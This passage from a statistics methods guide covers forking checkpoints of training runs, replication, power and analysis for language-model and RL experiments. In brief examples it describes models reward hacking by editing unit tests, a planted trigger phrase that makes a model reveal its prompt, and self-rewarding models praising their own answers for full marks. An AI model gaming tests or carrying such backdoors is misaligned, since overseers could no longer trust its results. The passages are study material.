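One row moved the weights 44.1% as far as a new seed would, but with only a small loss barrier. Speck and Shepard conclude that the model stayed within its basin. The exact ratios are uncertain. Two networks can perform the same computation with their internal units in a different order, which inflates the distance between seeds, so 44.1% is probably too low. The barrier between seeds may also be close to the highest that the loss can reach.

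All three passages moved the weights by distances within 2% of one another at every checkpoint examined, even though one was random characters and another was a biography. A large distance from the control therefore shows that training amplified a change, but not what the change contained.

#### Whether pairing still helped at the end

Speck and Shepard report that pairing by seed "recovers almost nothing" when they compare the final barriers of the two biography arms. The barriers' standard deviations across seeds were 0.0161 and 0.0236. If the two arms were independent, the difference between their barriers would have a standard deviation of 0.0286, and the observed value was 0.0277. This implies a correlation of about 0.07, although with eight seeds the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.67 to 0.74.

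Each barrier already compares a treated arm with its own control, so this result doesn't show that pairing fails for other outcomes. The difference in held-out loss between the two biography arms had a standard deviation of only 0.0011 nats. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the loss of a single model varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.0082, which would give 0.0116 for the difference between two independent models. The models and data were different, but if the losses here varied even roughly as much, matching the seeds removed most of the noise even after 9,000 steps. Some of that benefit would have come from the shared starting weights rather than the shared draws.

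#### Learning and losing the passage

The models did learn from the passages at first. To isolate this, Speck and Shepard compared the two biography arms with each other, because the rows they received differed only in the passage. At step 249, each arm predicted its own passage better than the other arm did:

| Passage | Advantage at step 249 | Advantage at the final step | Smallest final advantage the test would detect 80% of the time |
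|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pianist | 0.039 nats | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Real drummer | 0.044 nats | −0.009 | 0.079 |

Neither final advantage differs detectably from zero. For the pianist, the test would probably have detected an advantage of the original size, so most of that advantage had evidently disappeared. The evidence for the drummer is weaker, because the test could easily have missed an advantage of 0.044.

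Comparing each treated arm with its control would have been misleading. By the end of training, one arm differed from its control by 0.052 nats on a passage it had never seen, in the same direction at all eight seeds. Speck and Shepard attribute this to a drift that the treated runs shared. The treated rows also shared about 830 tokens of surrounding text that the control never saw. Only the comparison between treated arms removes the effects of that text and of a general disturbance.

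The horizon therefore determines whether a fork detects any learning from the passage. The experiment used one model size, one branch point and one pair of biographies, so it doesn't establish how quickly models forget other texts.

### Differences between checkpoints and noise between pairs

Speck and Shepard ran one fork per seed, so they could not separate variation between checkpoints from continuation noise. Truong could separate them in the weight-decay experiment, which had three pairs from each of 114 checkpoints from 20 training runs. The response variable was the change in the base-10 logarithm of the test loss.

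After 500 steps, the variance of the response was 0.133 between checkpoints and 0.009 between repeated pairs from the same checkpoint. One standard deviation between checkpoints corresponds to a factor of 2.3 in test loss, compared with 1.25 between repeated pairs. The share of variance that lay between checkpoints fell as the horizon grew:

| Horizon | Share of variance between checkpoints | Continuation variance relative to checkpoint variance |
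|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 steps | 0.53 | 0.88 |

The variance between checkpoints grew, but continuation noise grew much faster. At 500 steps, a single pair gave a good estimate of how its checkpoint responds to the treatment. By 2,000 steps, the result of one pair depended almost as much on its draws as on its checkpoint.

This share describes the variation that remains after subtracting one arm from the other, so it shows how repeatable the measured effects are. It is not the correlation between the arms and does not show how much noise the subtraction removed.

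These horizons shouldn't be applied directly to language models. Truong's network was a one-layer transformer learning to add numbers modulo 97, and the experiment tested only one treatment. All the checkpoints came from before the network generalized. Networks often generalize abruptly on this task, so a small difference in timing could produce a large difference in test loss 1,000 steps later. That may explain some of the rapid growth in noise. Truong also warns that the high repeatability at 500 steps may depend on the unusually structured way such networks learn.

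### Choosing a branch point and horizon

Since stability varies with the model, the stage of training and the outcome, the best guide is a pilot on the run that the experimenter plans to fork:

1. Measure the behavior at the original run's saved checkpoints, and find where it begins to form.
2. Choose three to five possible branch points, with at least one before the behavior forms. Avoid the first few percent of training and the steps around loss spikes, unless the claim is about them.
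3. Run about ten pairs from each branch point, giving each pair its own shared draws.
4. Measure both arms at several horizons, such as 100, 500, 2,000 and 8,000 steps.
5. At each horizon, calculate the correlation between the treated and control outcomes across the pairs. Plot it against the horizon, with a separate line for each branch point.
6. Fix the branch point and horizon, then run the main experiment with new seeds.

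Each line should use pairs from a single checkpoint, so that differences between checkpoints don't inflate the correlation. One long pair can supply every horizon, unless the learning rate has to decay before each measurement, in which case each horizon needs its own short decay.

The lines will be rough, because with ten pairs and normally distributed outcomes, a measured correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval from about 0.34 to 0.95. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 should influence the choice, but a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 should not.

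The correlation also needs to be read alongside the size of the effect. Suppose a pilot from step 10,000 of the river example gave these results:

| Horizon | Average effect | Standard deviation in each arm | Correlation | Standard deviation of the paired difference | Size of effect relative to that deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.006 | 3.2 |
| 500 | −0.07 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.022 | 3.2 |
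| 2,000 | −0.11 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.045 | 2.5 |
| 8,000 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.7 |

The effect is largest at 2,000 steps but slightly easier to detect at 100 or 500. By 8,000 steps, the effect has shrunk and pairing barely helps. If the claim is about what the model learns from its next few hundred batches, 500 steps is a good horizon. If it is about what the model retains much later, the experimenter has to measure at 8,000 steps, which will take many more pairs. The pilot shows how much compute each horizon would take, but which horizons are relevant depends on the claim.

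Choosing the branch point involves a different compromise. Later checkpoints in one pretraining run are often more stable, but the model may already have learned the behavior. For a horizon of 2,000 steps, the pilot might show:

| Branch point | Probability of the right river before branching | Correlation after 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Step 500 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Step 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Step 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
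| Step 40,000 | 0.70 | 0.9 |

Branching at step 40,000 gives the least noise, but by then the model has usually learned the answer. Editing later documents could show whether they help it retain the fact, but not whether it learned the fact from such documents. At step 500 the model has learned almost nothing about the river, but sharing draws removes little noise. Step 4,000 is a reasonable choice for a claim about initial learning, and step 10,000 for a claim about how further documents strengthen partial knowledge.

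A coarse measure can miss a behavior that has begun to form. The probability of the right answer may rise tenfold while accuracy stays at zero because another answer is still more likely. Accuracy can hide treatment effects for the same reason. Truong used test loss because, 500 steps after branching, accuracy was below 1% for 61% of checkpoints and above 99% for another 14%, so most paired differences in accuracy would have been zero whether or not the treatment had changed the network.

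Sometimes a behavior forms during the unstable early part of training, and no branch point is both early enough and stable. The experimenter can then run more pairs, or shorten the horizon if the claim allows it. Measuring a more specific outcome can also help. Speck and Shepard detected learning at step 249 by scoring the passage itself, while the overall training loss did not separate the two biographies. Training a new run with a longer warm-up might also make the early branch points more stable, but the claim would then apply to the new training recipe, not the original.

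## How many forks to run and how to analyse them

After using a pilot to choose the branch point and horizon, the experimenter has to decide how many pairs to run and where to start them. Twelve pairs could all start from one checkpoint, from twelve checkpoints of one run, or from twelve runs with different initial weights. If the checkpoints already exist, these designs take the same amount of compute but support different claims.

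### Levels of replication

Randomness enters a fork experiment at four levels:

| Level | What varies | What more of it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | Initial weights and data order before the branch point | That the effect holds for the training recipe |
| Checkpoint within a run | Stage of training | That the effect holds across that run |
| Continuation seed | Batches, dropout and other draws after the branch point | That the effect holds at that checkpoint under other draws |
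| Evaluation item | Test questions | That the effect holds for other questions of the same kind |

Adding observations at one level does not reduce the uncertainty at the levels above it. An experimenter who asks the two river models 5,000 questions will know precisely how those two models differ, but will still have only one pair. Counting such observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) illustrates it with a network simulation that sends a million packets in a single run, which is still one replication.

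This mistake is easy to make with forks because copying a checkpoint takes almost no compute. *Using Action-Conditioned Lookahead in a Learned Game Policy* (2026) compares ways of training an agent to play a tank game. Every version continued from the same checkpoint with the same three seeds, and each resulting agent played 3,000 test episodes. As the paper points out, each version therefore has 9,000 episodes but only one early training history. One analysis in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* uses 90 paired continuations from three training runs. It checks whether measurements at a checkpoint predict what happens next by fitting a predictor on two runs and testing it on the third, instead of splitting the 90 pairs at random.

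Truong's weight-decay experiment had 342 pairs, but its intervals are based on ten independent units. The 20 training runs formed ten couples. The two runs in each couple had the same initial weights and batches and differed only in their usual weight decay, so Truong treated each couple as one block.

Pairing can make pseudoreplication less harmful. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in an AI agent's stored notes, ignoring the seed made the standard errors of average error rates too small by a factor of about 1.8. For paired contrasts, standard errors that ignored the seed were within about 15% of those that accounted for it, because the contrast had already removed most of what observations with the same seed had in common. Pairing may not help a fork experiment as much if the effect itself varies between checkpoints.

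### Dividing pairs between checkpoints

Suppose the experimenter forks C checkpoints and runs R pairs from each. Let σ_c² be the variance of the true effect between checkpoints, and σ_w² the variance between repeated pairs from one checkpoint. The variance of the average paired difference is

Var = σ_c²/C + σ_w²/(CR)

More pairs from the same checkpoints reduce σ_w²/(CR) but leave σ_c²/C unchanged. Truong's values at 500 steps were σ_c² = 0.1334 and σ_w² = 0.00945. For twelve pairs, they give:

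| Design | Standard error of the average effect | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 checkpoints, 1 pair each | 0.109 | ±0.24 |
| 4 checkpoints, 3 pairs each | 0.185 | ±0.59 |
| 1 checkpoint, 12 pairs | 0.366 | The data can't provide one |

The intervals differ more than the standard errors because four checkpoints also give a poor estimate of the variation between checkpoints. Even unlimited pairs from the same four checkpoints would reduce the standard error only to 0.183.

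An experimenter who forked all twelve pairs from a single checkpoint and treated them as independent would calculate a standard error of about 0.028. This standard error is correct for a claim about that checkpoint, but 13 times too small for a claim about checkpoints in general.

These figures leave out differences between original runs, which Truong removed before estimating the two variances. For a claim about a training recipe, the variance needs another term, σ_s²/S, where σ_s² is the variance of the effect between runs and S is the number of runs. Using twelve checkpoints from one run doesn't reduce that term, because S is still 1.

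#### When to run several pairs per checkpoint

For a fixed number of pairs, spreading them over as many checkpoints as possible always gives the most precise average. The answer can change if new checkpoints are expensive. Let k_c be the cost of obtaining another checkpoint and k_p the cost of running one pair, so that the whole experiment costs C(k_c + k_pR). Minimizing the variance for a fixed total cost gives

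R = √((k_c/k_p) × (σ_w²/σ_c²))

If the original runs have already saved plenty of checkpoints, k_c is close to zero and one pair per checkpoint is best. With Truong's values at 500 steps, a second pair is worthwhile only if a new checkpoint takes more than 28 times as many training steps as a pair. A pair takes 1,000 steps at that horizon, so the new checkpoint would have to take over 28,000, almost as many as one of Truong's complete runs.

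Longer horizons favor more pairs per checkpoint because continuation noise grows. At 2,000 steps, σ_w² was 0.88 times σ_c². If every checkpoint needed its own new run of 30,000 steps, the formula would give 2.6 pairs per checkpoint. If the same variance ratio held for a language model with a branch point at step 500,000, it would give about ten, and concentrating the pairs on a few checkpoints would use compute better.

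The pilot also needs at least two pairs from some checkpoints, because with only one pair per checkpoint you can't tell how much of the spread is continuation noise. If the claim is about a single checkpoint, every pair should start there.

### Separating seed noise from test noise

The number of test items also affects how many runs an experiment needs. Reveron-Fonseca measured this in the comparison of networks with and without memory on small maps. After training 60 agents, 30 of each kind, Reveron-Fonseca replayed every saved model three times with its weights fixed and only the random choice of actions changing. For a paired gap on m test maps, with r evaluations of each model, the variance per seed is

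V = σ_seed² + σ_seed×map²/m + σ_noise²/(mr)

Here σ_seed² is the variance in the gap from one training seed to another, σ_seed×map² measures how much the map's effect on the gap differs between seeds, and σ_noise² is the variance in the gap when the same models replay the same map. Detecting a true gap δ with 80% probability then takes about 7.85V/δ² seeds.

| Outcome | Seeds to detect a 10-point gap, one evaluation per model | With three evaluations |
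|---|---|---|
| Success rate after training | 11 | 9 |
| Average success rate during training | 3 | 2 |
| Whether the agent learned the task, yes or no | 93 | 46 |

The yes-or-no outcome depended on two successive test scores passing a threshold, and evaluation noise accounted for 76% of its variance. Evaluating the saved models again changed the outcome for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. For the final success rate, evaluation noise accounted for only 25% of the variance in the gap, so repeating evaluations only slightly reduced the number of seeds needed. The average during training needs the fewest seeds, but a 10-point gap in that average is a different and probably larger effect than a 10-point gap at the end.

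Claims about new maps need more maps rather than more seeds. Estimating the gap to within 5 points took 21 seeds for the 64 test maps, but would take 178 seeds for maps in general if the experimenter still tested only on those 64.

Other experiments show that the right remedy depends on the outcome being measured. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained many image classifiers that differed only in their seeds and split the test set in two. Networks that did well on one half did no better than average on the other, so their apparent differences came mostly from having a finite test set. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how reliably networks resist small changes to their inputs. The correlations between seeds' scores on different test sets were 0.96 and 0.46, compared with 0.03 in the earlier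 paper. A larger test set would therefore remove much of the noise in ordinary accuracy, but far less of the noise in robustness.

### One difference per independent block

The simplest sound analysis reduces the data to one number for each independent block. For a claim about a training recipe, each original run is a block. The experimenter subtracts the control arm's result from the treated arm's in every pair, averages these differences within each checkpoint, and averages the checkpoints within each run. For a claim about a single checkpoint, each pair with its own random draws is a block.

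Suppose the river experiment used eight original runs and gave these average differences:

−0.14, −0.09, −0.17, −0.05, −0.12, +0.02, −0.10, −0.15

The eight differences have a mean of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.061. A paired t interval is the mean plus or minus t × SD/√n, where t is 2.36 for eight blocks. This gives an interval from −0.151 to −0.049. The method assumes that the average of the differences is roughly normally distributed.

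A sign-flip test replaces that assumption with symmetry. If the effects were distributed symmetrically around zero, each difference would be just as likely to have the opposite sign. Eight differences have 2⁸ = 256 possible sign combinations, and only four of them put the average at least as far from zero as −0.10, so the p-value is 4/256, or 0.016.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that an average effect of zero is not enough to justify this test, which also requires the effects to be symmetric around zero. If a treatment slightly helps most checkpoints and badly harms a few, its effects could average to zero without being symmetric. Symmetry matters particularly for deterministic forks, because a treatment that did nothing would make every difference exactly zero, so the useful question is whether the effects average to zero.

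With n blocks, a two-sided sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 2/2ⁿ, so a p-value below 0.05 requires at least six blocks. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), the paired differences for three seeds were all positive (0.035, 0.033 and 0.002), but the p-value was 0.25, the minimum for three blocks, and the t interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) used six blocks for its main comparison of ways to repeat training data.

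The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling. The experimenter draws eight blocks at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, calculates their average, and does this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these averages. *OSCC* (2026) advises keeping both arms of a pair together in each resample; separating them loses the benefit of the shared draws. In the river example, the interval would run from roughly −0.14 to −0.06. The bootstrap is most useful for outcomes with no simple formula for their standard error, but its intervals are too narrow when there are few blocks.

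If some runs supply many more checkpoints than others, a mixed model can weight them sensibly. It describes each paired difference as a sum:

difference = average effect + run effect + checkpoint effect + continuation noise

and estimates the variance of each part along with the average effect. Truong fitted such a model and also calculated the variances directly from the spread of the data. The estimated share of variance between checkpoints agreed to four decimal places. A bootstrap over the ten blocks gave an interval from 0.89 to 0.97 for that share. A mixed model can't make up for missing replication, however. With three original runs, its estimate of the variance between runs will be very poor however many pairs each run supplies.

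### The Multi-Bootstrap

The bootstrap can also cover several levels at once. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 versions of the language model BERT, trained with different initial weights and data orders. Their Multi-Bootstrap resamples the training seeds and the test examples together:

1. Draw 25 seeds at random from the 25, allowing repeats.
2. Draw a test set of the original size from the test examples in the same way.
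3. Calculate the average score of the chosen models on the chosen examples.
4. Repeat many times and use the spread of the averages as the uncertainty.

In a paired comparison, both arms use the same resampled seeds and examples. If each seed has several fine-tuning runs, the procedure averages them first.

Sellam and colleagues applied this to gender bias. They continued training each of the 25 models for 50,000 steps on text in which they had randomly swapped gendered pronouns. They then trained systems on top of the models to identify whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how closely the systems' errors correlated with the real proportions of men and women in 60 occupations. This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the original models, so the measured bias would have depended heavily on which model they tested. The extra training lowered the average correlation from 0.423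 to 0.261, and the paired Multi-Bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.001 for this difference.

The result is strong evidence that the whole procedure reduces the measured bias in models of this kind. It is weaker evidence that swapping the pronouns caused the reduction, because the control was the original checkpoint. A control trained for 50,000 more steps on ordinary text would have separated the effect of the swapped pronouns from that of further training.

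Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 new models on the altered text from the beginning. These had a lower average correlation than the models with extra training, by 0.064, but no shared checkpoints to pair them by. The p-value depended on what the bootstrap resampled:

| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Training seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Resampling only the seeds would have made the difference look well established, when it might not hold for a different set of occupations.

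Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated the opposite mistake, resampling only the test items. When the variation between runs was large, a nominal 95% interval contained the true difference only about 53% of the time, whether each method had two runs or twelve. Resampling both runs and test items raised this to 84% with two runs per method and 94% to 95% with five to eight. An experimenter with two or three blocks is therefore better off with a t interval, even though it will be wide.

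### The smallest effect a design can detect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a design would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. For n pairs whose differences have standard deviation s, it is approximately

MDE = (t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈) × s/√n

where the two t values come from the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, the difference in loss barrier between the two biography arms had a standard deviation of 0.0277 across eight seeds. The minimum detectable effect is (2.36 + 0.90) × 0.0277/√8 = 0.032, about a fifth of the average barrier. For the same standard deviation, other numbers of pairs give:

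| Pairs | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.047 |
| 8 | 0.032 |
| 12 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.018 |

Going from three pairs to eight increases sensitivity far more than the square root of n would suggest, because the t values also fall. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (Basavaraj and Kumar, 2026) uses a simpler formula, 2.9s/√n. The constant 2.9 suits about 30 pairs, so with eight it makes a design look slightly more sensitive than it is.

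The standard deviation is usually estimated from a pilot, and the estimate may be far off. With five pilot pairs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Knopov and Shvai found that planning with an upper confidence bound on the pilot's variance made experiments much less likely to be too small.

An observed difference can be statistically significant even if it is smaller than the minimum detectable effect. With eight pairs and a standard deviation of 0.0277, an average difference of more than 0.023 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. If the true effect is 0.01, the result will usually not be significant, and any significant result in the right direction will be more than twice the true effect.

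### Null results and evidence of no effect

A difference that isn't statistically significant may mean that the treatment has no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. A claim of no important effect needs an equivalence test, like the one for a re-estimated optimizer state. The whole confidence interval must lie within the equivalence margin. A 90% interval is enough at the usual 5% error rate, because the test consists of two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin.

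Knopov and Shvai give an example of a null result that was almost inevitable. An earlier study by Knopov compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs of each. The methods' average scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the test could not establish that the difference was within a margin of 0.01. Given how much the runs varied, the test had only about a 3% chance of establishing this even if the methods were equally good. Raising that chance to 80% would have taken twelve runs per method.

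Showing that there is no meaningful effect often takes more compute than showing that there is one. With paired forks, showing that an effect lies within ±δ takes about 8.6s²/δ² pairs if the true effect is zero, where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. If s is 0.0277, a margin of ±0.01 requires almost 70 pairs.

A null result can be informative if its interval excludes the effects that matter. Basavaraj and Kumar trained three versions of small language models from scratch, using the same eight seeds for each version. The treated version could learn to remove the part of each attention head's output that lay along a vector the head computes from the current token. The sham version could do the same for an arbitrary fixed direction.

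The treatment lowered the loss by 0.0029 nats relative to the unmodified model. The sham raised it by 0.0011, with a 95% interval from −0.0003 to +0.0024. This interval makes an improvement of more than 0.0003 implausible, so removing an arbitrary direction can't account for the treatment's benefit. It doesn't establish that the sham had no effect, because it includes harm nearly as large as that benefit.

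Basavaraj and Kumar also compared the treated arm directly with the sham arm, and found a difference of −0.0040 nats (p = 0.0018). Experimenters should do this whenever they have a sham arm, because a significant difference from the control in only one of the two arms doesn't show that the arms differ from each other.

### Choices made after seeing the results

An experimenter with three branch points, four horizons and five metrics has 60 results to choose from. If the treatment did nothing and the results were independent, at least one would be significant at the 5% level in about 95% of such experiments. Results from the same forks are correlated, which lowers this figure, but the risk is still serious. Choosing the largest estimate also exaggerates the effect. If the true effect is zero, the largest of twelve independent estimates is on average 1.6 standard errors above zero.

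The choice of horizon can change the sign of the estimated effect. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, the estimated effect on the grammar test changed sign between measurement windows in five or six of twelve comparisons. Averages over other language tasks moved by at most 0.3 points. The paper therefore averages over checkpoints from the second half of training instead of using only the last one.

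Adjustments meant to reduce noise can also increase it if the data determine which adjustment to use. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) tested measurements from early in training as control variates. Picking the measurement that seemed to predict the outcome best increased the variance in six of nine settings. Always using the validation loss a third of the way through training reduced the variance by 7% to 18% for one architecture, but increased it for another.

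The experimenter can guard against such choices by writing down the claim, one main outcome and one analysis beforehand, and labelling everything else exploratory. If several main tests are needed, Holm's correction limits the chance of any false positive. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests m, the next by m − 1, and so on, and stops at the first one that is no longer significant. With few seeds, corrections make real effects much harder to detect. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* corrects one set of 20 comparisons, each with three seeds, by widening all the intervals by the same factor, which raises the multiplier on the standard error from 4.3 to almost 20.

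Reveron-Fonseca went further by setting aside 64 new maps and opening them only after fixing the analysis. The plan required the agent with memory to do at least 15 points better than a memory-free agent that had access to the time. The gap was 3.3 points, with a corrected p-value of 0.041, so Reveron-Fonseca reported that the data did not support the hypothesis. Without the threshold, someone could have presented the same result as a significant benefit of memory. Reveron-Fonseca also added an arm after looking at 46 of the 80 runs in the main phase, and labelled its results exploratory.

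#### Runs that diverge

Dropping runs that fail can hide an effect of the treatment. Suppose an optimizer change raises accuracy by 1 point in seven pairs, but in three others the treated arm diverges and its accuracy falls 40 points below the control's. The average effect is −11.3 points across all ten pairs, but +1 point if the failed runs are dropped. The remaining seven pairs can't show what the treatment does in general, because the treatment may have determined which runs failed.

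Both numbers are worth reporting, along with how often each arm diverged. If three treated runs diverge and no control runs do, that is weak evidence that the treatment causes divergence, since an exact test on the pairs gives a p-value of 0.25. But it is a good reason to run more pairs before recommending the change. If an arm stops because of a power cut, the experimenter can rerun it from the same checkpoint with the same draws.

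Some published experiments have such gaps. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) uses three seeds for nearly all its pretraining comparisons, but only two for one configuration, because the third run diverged. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) excludes two networks that collapsed, one of them to chance accuracy. Both papers disclose this, so readers can judge whether the failures affect the conclusions.

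### Many experiments in one training run

A fork requires a separate continuation of training for each arm and usually answers one question. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) instead put ten experiments into a single training run in *Train Once, Answer All*. They retrained the 1B version of OLMo 2 for 100,000 steps on 210 billion tokens, of which the experiments altered 1.8%. Each experiment changed different data and had its own outcome. One inserted texts about invented people and places, then tested the model on them. Another inserted answers to benchmark questions, and a third inserted a trigger phrase that made the model reveal its prompt.

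One run can be informative when you compare items within it. In the benchmark experiment, seeing questions four times inflated the model's accuracy on them by about one percentage point, and seeing them 144 times inflated it by 19 points. The same run produced both figures, so a lucky initialization can't easily explain the gap between them. Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies that had used separate training runs, and all five reproduced the main findings.

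The design depends on the experiments not affecting one another. For example, practice on math problems might make a model better at benchmark questions, which would distort the measured effect of the leaked answers. Bordt and Pawelczyk check for this with continual pretraining dependence testing. Before the full run, they continue training from an existing checkpoint with the experiments' data and test whether one experiment changes another's outcome. Because this continuation is short, it could miss interactions that take longer to develop. They found negligible interactions among their ten experiments. The method did detect dependencies between language benchmarks that earlier work had reported, so it can find interference when it exists.

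| | Checkpoint fork | Many experiments in one run |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable treatments | Almost any change to training, including the optimizer or schedule | Small changes to separate parts of the data |
| Comparison | Another continuation of the same checkpoint | Other items in the same run, or a similar model without the experiments |
| Main threat | Continuation noise and poorly matched arms | Interference between experiments |
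| What a general claim needs | More original runs | More original runs |

Ten experiments in one run share one initialization and one data order. Testing the model on hundreds of invented facts can show how well it learned facts of that kind, but not how much the result would vary if the whole run were repeated.

An experimenter can combine the two designs. Instead of using one fact about one river, they could use 200 unrelated facts, randomly divided into two groups. One arm trains on the original documents for the first group and edited documents for the second, and the other arm does the reverse. Each arm serves as the control for the other, and both receive about the same amount of editing. A single pair of arms then gives a much more precise estimate of the average effect across facts, provided that learning one fact doesn't affect another. To make a claim about the training recipe,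 the experimenter would still average the 200 effects into one number for each original run.

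## Forking reinforcement learning runs

The forks described so far train on data that exists before the branch point, so the experimenter can save a fixed list of examples and train both arms on it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes much of its own training data. Once the arms' weights differ, the answers they train on differ too, and the experimenter has to decide whether to count those differences as part of the effect being measured.

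### How samples carry the effect

At each training step, a language model learning to write programs receives some problems and samples several answers to each. A grader, here a set of automatic tests, scores the answers. GRPO, a common training method, then makes answers that score above the average for their problem more likely and those that score below it less likely. The model's current distribution over answers is called its policy.

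Suppose the model sometimes passes by editing the tests instead of fixing the program. In the treated arm, the grader gives such answers a score of zero. The effect then spreads in a loop:

treatment → update → policy → samples → scores → next update → policy → …

The answers the model generates are a mediator, a variable through which the treatment produces part of its effect. If both arms trained on the same answers, the experiment would not measure the part of the effect that comes from changing which answers the model generates.

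That part can be large, because training can reward a strategy only when the model uses it. If each answer has a 1% chance of using some strategy, a group of 16 answers has a 15% chance of including it, compared with 28% if each answer's chance is 2%. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation in which the change in an answer's probability is proportional to its current probability times a term for how well it and related answers score, plus noise. If that term raised the probability by a tenth of its current value at each update, strategies starting at 1% and 2% would reach 6.7% and 13.5% after 20 updates. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates the same "rich-get-richer" pattern.

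Chance differences in sampling can grow in the same way. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a 2-billion-parameter chat model 60 times from the same starting point, with the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. Half of the runs used a question about the model shaping itself to ask for the reward, and half used a plain request to grade the answer. After 600 steps, some models claimed to have feelings, one kind professed loyalty to a political party, and others had learned to praise their own answers as deserving full marks. Results varied across seeds, so a single run with each question would have been weak evidence about the effect of the wording. A fixed grader would probably produce less variation, since in Zhong's runs the grader changed along with the policy.

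### Free sampling and replay

Let S₀ be the answers that the control arm samples when it runs freely, and S₁ those that the treated arm samples. Let Y(a, S) be the outcome when an arm applies treatment a to the answers in S. Two designs then estimate different quantities:

| Design | What the arms train on | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| Free sampling | Each arm trains on its own answers | Total effect: Y(1, S₁) − Y(0, S₀) |
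| Replay | Both arms train on the control arm's recorded answers | Effect through the update alone: Y(1, S₀) − Y(0, S₀) |

In replay, the experimenter runs the control arm, records every answer, and trains the treated arm on those answers. If the treatment is a new grader, that grader rescores them.

Recording the treated arm's answers as well allows all four combinations. Suppose these are the rates at which the final models edit the tests:

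| | Control arm's answers | Treated arm's answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Original grader** | 30% | 24% |
| **New grader** | 18% | 8% |

The total effect is −22 points. The new grader lowers the rate by 12 points on the control arm's answers, which leaves 10 points for the change in samples. It lowers the rate by 16 points on the treated arm's answers, which leaves 6. The two splits are equally correct and differ because the grader's effect depends on which answers it scores, so the experimenter should report both.

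Free sampling is the right design for testing a claim about what a model learns from a reward, since anyone who adopts that reward will let the model sample freely. Replay suits a claim about the update rule, such as whether a model learns more from the same answers under a new loss function. Replay is a poor way to test a change to the prompt, which may work almost entirely by changing what the model writes.

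### When the record no longer matches the policy

Reinforcement learning updates assume that the answers came from the policy they are updating. For an answer y with advantage A(y), its score relative to the average, the intended gradient is

E[A(y) ∇log π(y)], with y drawn from the policy π.

In a replay, the answers come from another policy, μ. Using them without correction gives too much weight to answers that the treated arm would now rarely produce. In the example, the treated model may soon stop editing tests, but training will keep penalizing recorded answers that edit them. The model also never trains on any new strategy it would have discovered.

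Importance sampling corrects the weighting by multiplying each answer's contribution by π(y)/μ(y). This ratio is a product over tokens, so small differences accumulate. If the treated arm is 1% more likely than the control to choose each token of a 500-token answer, the answer's weight is about 145. A few answers can then dominate the gradient. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w, is the number of equally weighted answers that a group is equivalent to. If one answer in a group of 16 has a weight of 10 and the rest have weights of 0.4, the effective sample size is about 2.5. Reweighting also can't correct for strategies that are missing from the record.

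Ordinary reinforcement learning has a milder version of this problem, because most systems sample answers with one program, the inference engine, and compute gradients with another, the training engine. The two give slightly different probabilities even when they load the same weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies ways to correct for this token by token. In one trained model, the paper's upper bound on the noise in the gradient was more than twenty times as high with exact correction as with none. Exact correction also adjusts only for each token's probability given the text before it, not for how likely each engine was to produce that text.

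Many systems therefore cap the weights, which reduces noise but adds some bias. Yu and colleagues show that a fixed cap acts mainly on tokens the model was unsure about. The same difference in log-odds between engines can multiply the weight of a token with probability 0.1 by 2.5 while changing that of a token with probability 0.99 by less than 2%. They propose a cap that tightens as the model becomes more confident. Of the methods they compared, it gave the best average accuracy on all three models.

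In a fork, such bias affects the two arms unequally. The control arm replays its own answers, so its weights stay close to one, while the treated arm's weights drift. A cap then distorts only the treated arm's updates, and the distortion looks like a treatment effect. To make the arms more alike, the experimenter can have the branch-point model write the answers for both, although both records then go stale. The experimenter can also keep replays very short by sampling fresh answers at several points along the control run, computing one update under each treatment, and comparing the two. This measures the immediate effect at each point without a stale record.

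### Sharing the randomness in token choice

With free sampling, the arms can still share the random numbers that choose their tokens. Suppose the next token is either "for" or "while", and the sampler picks "for" when a random number u is below the model's probability for it. If that probability is 0.60 in one arm and 0.62 in the other, the arms get different tokens 2% of the time when they share u, compared with 48% when each draws its own.

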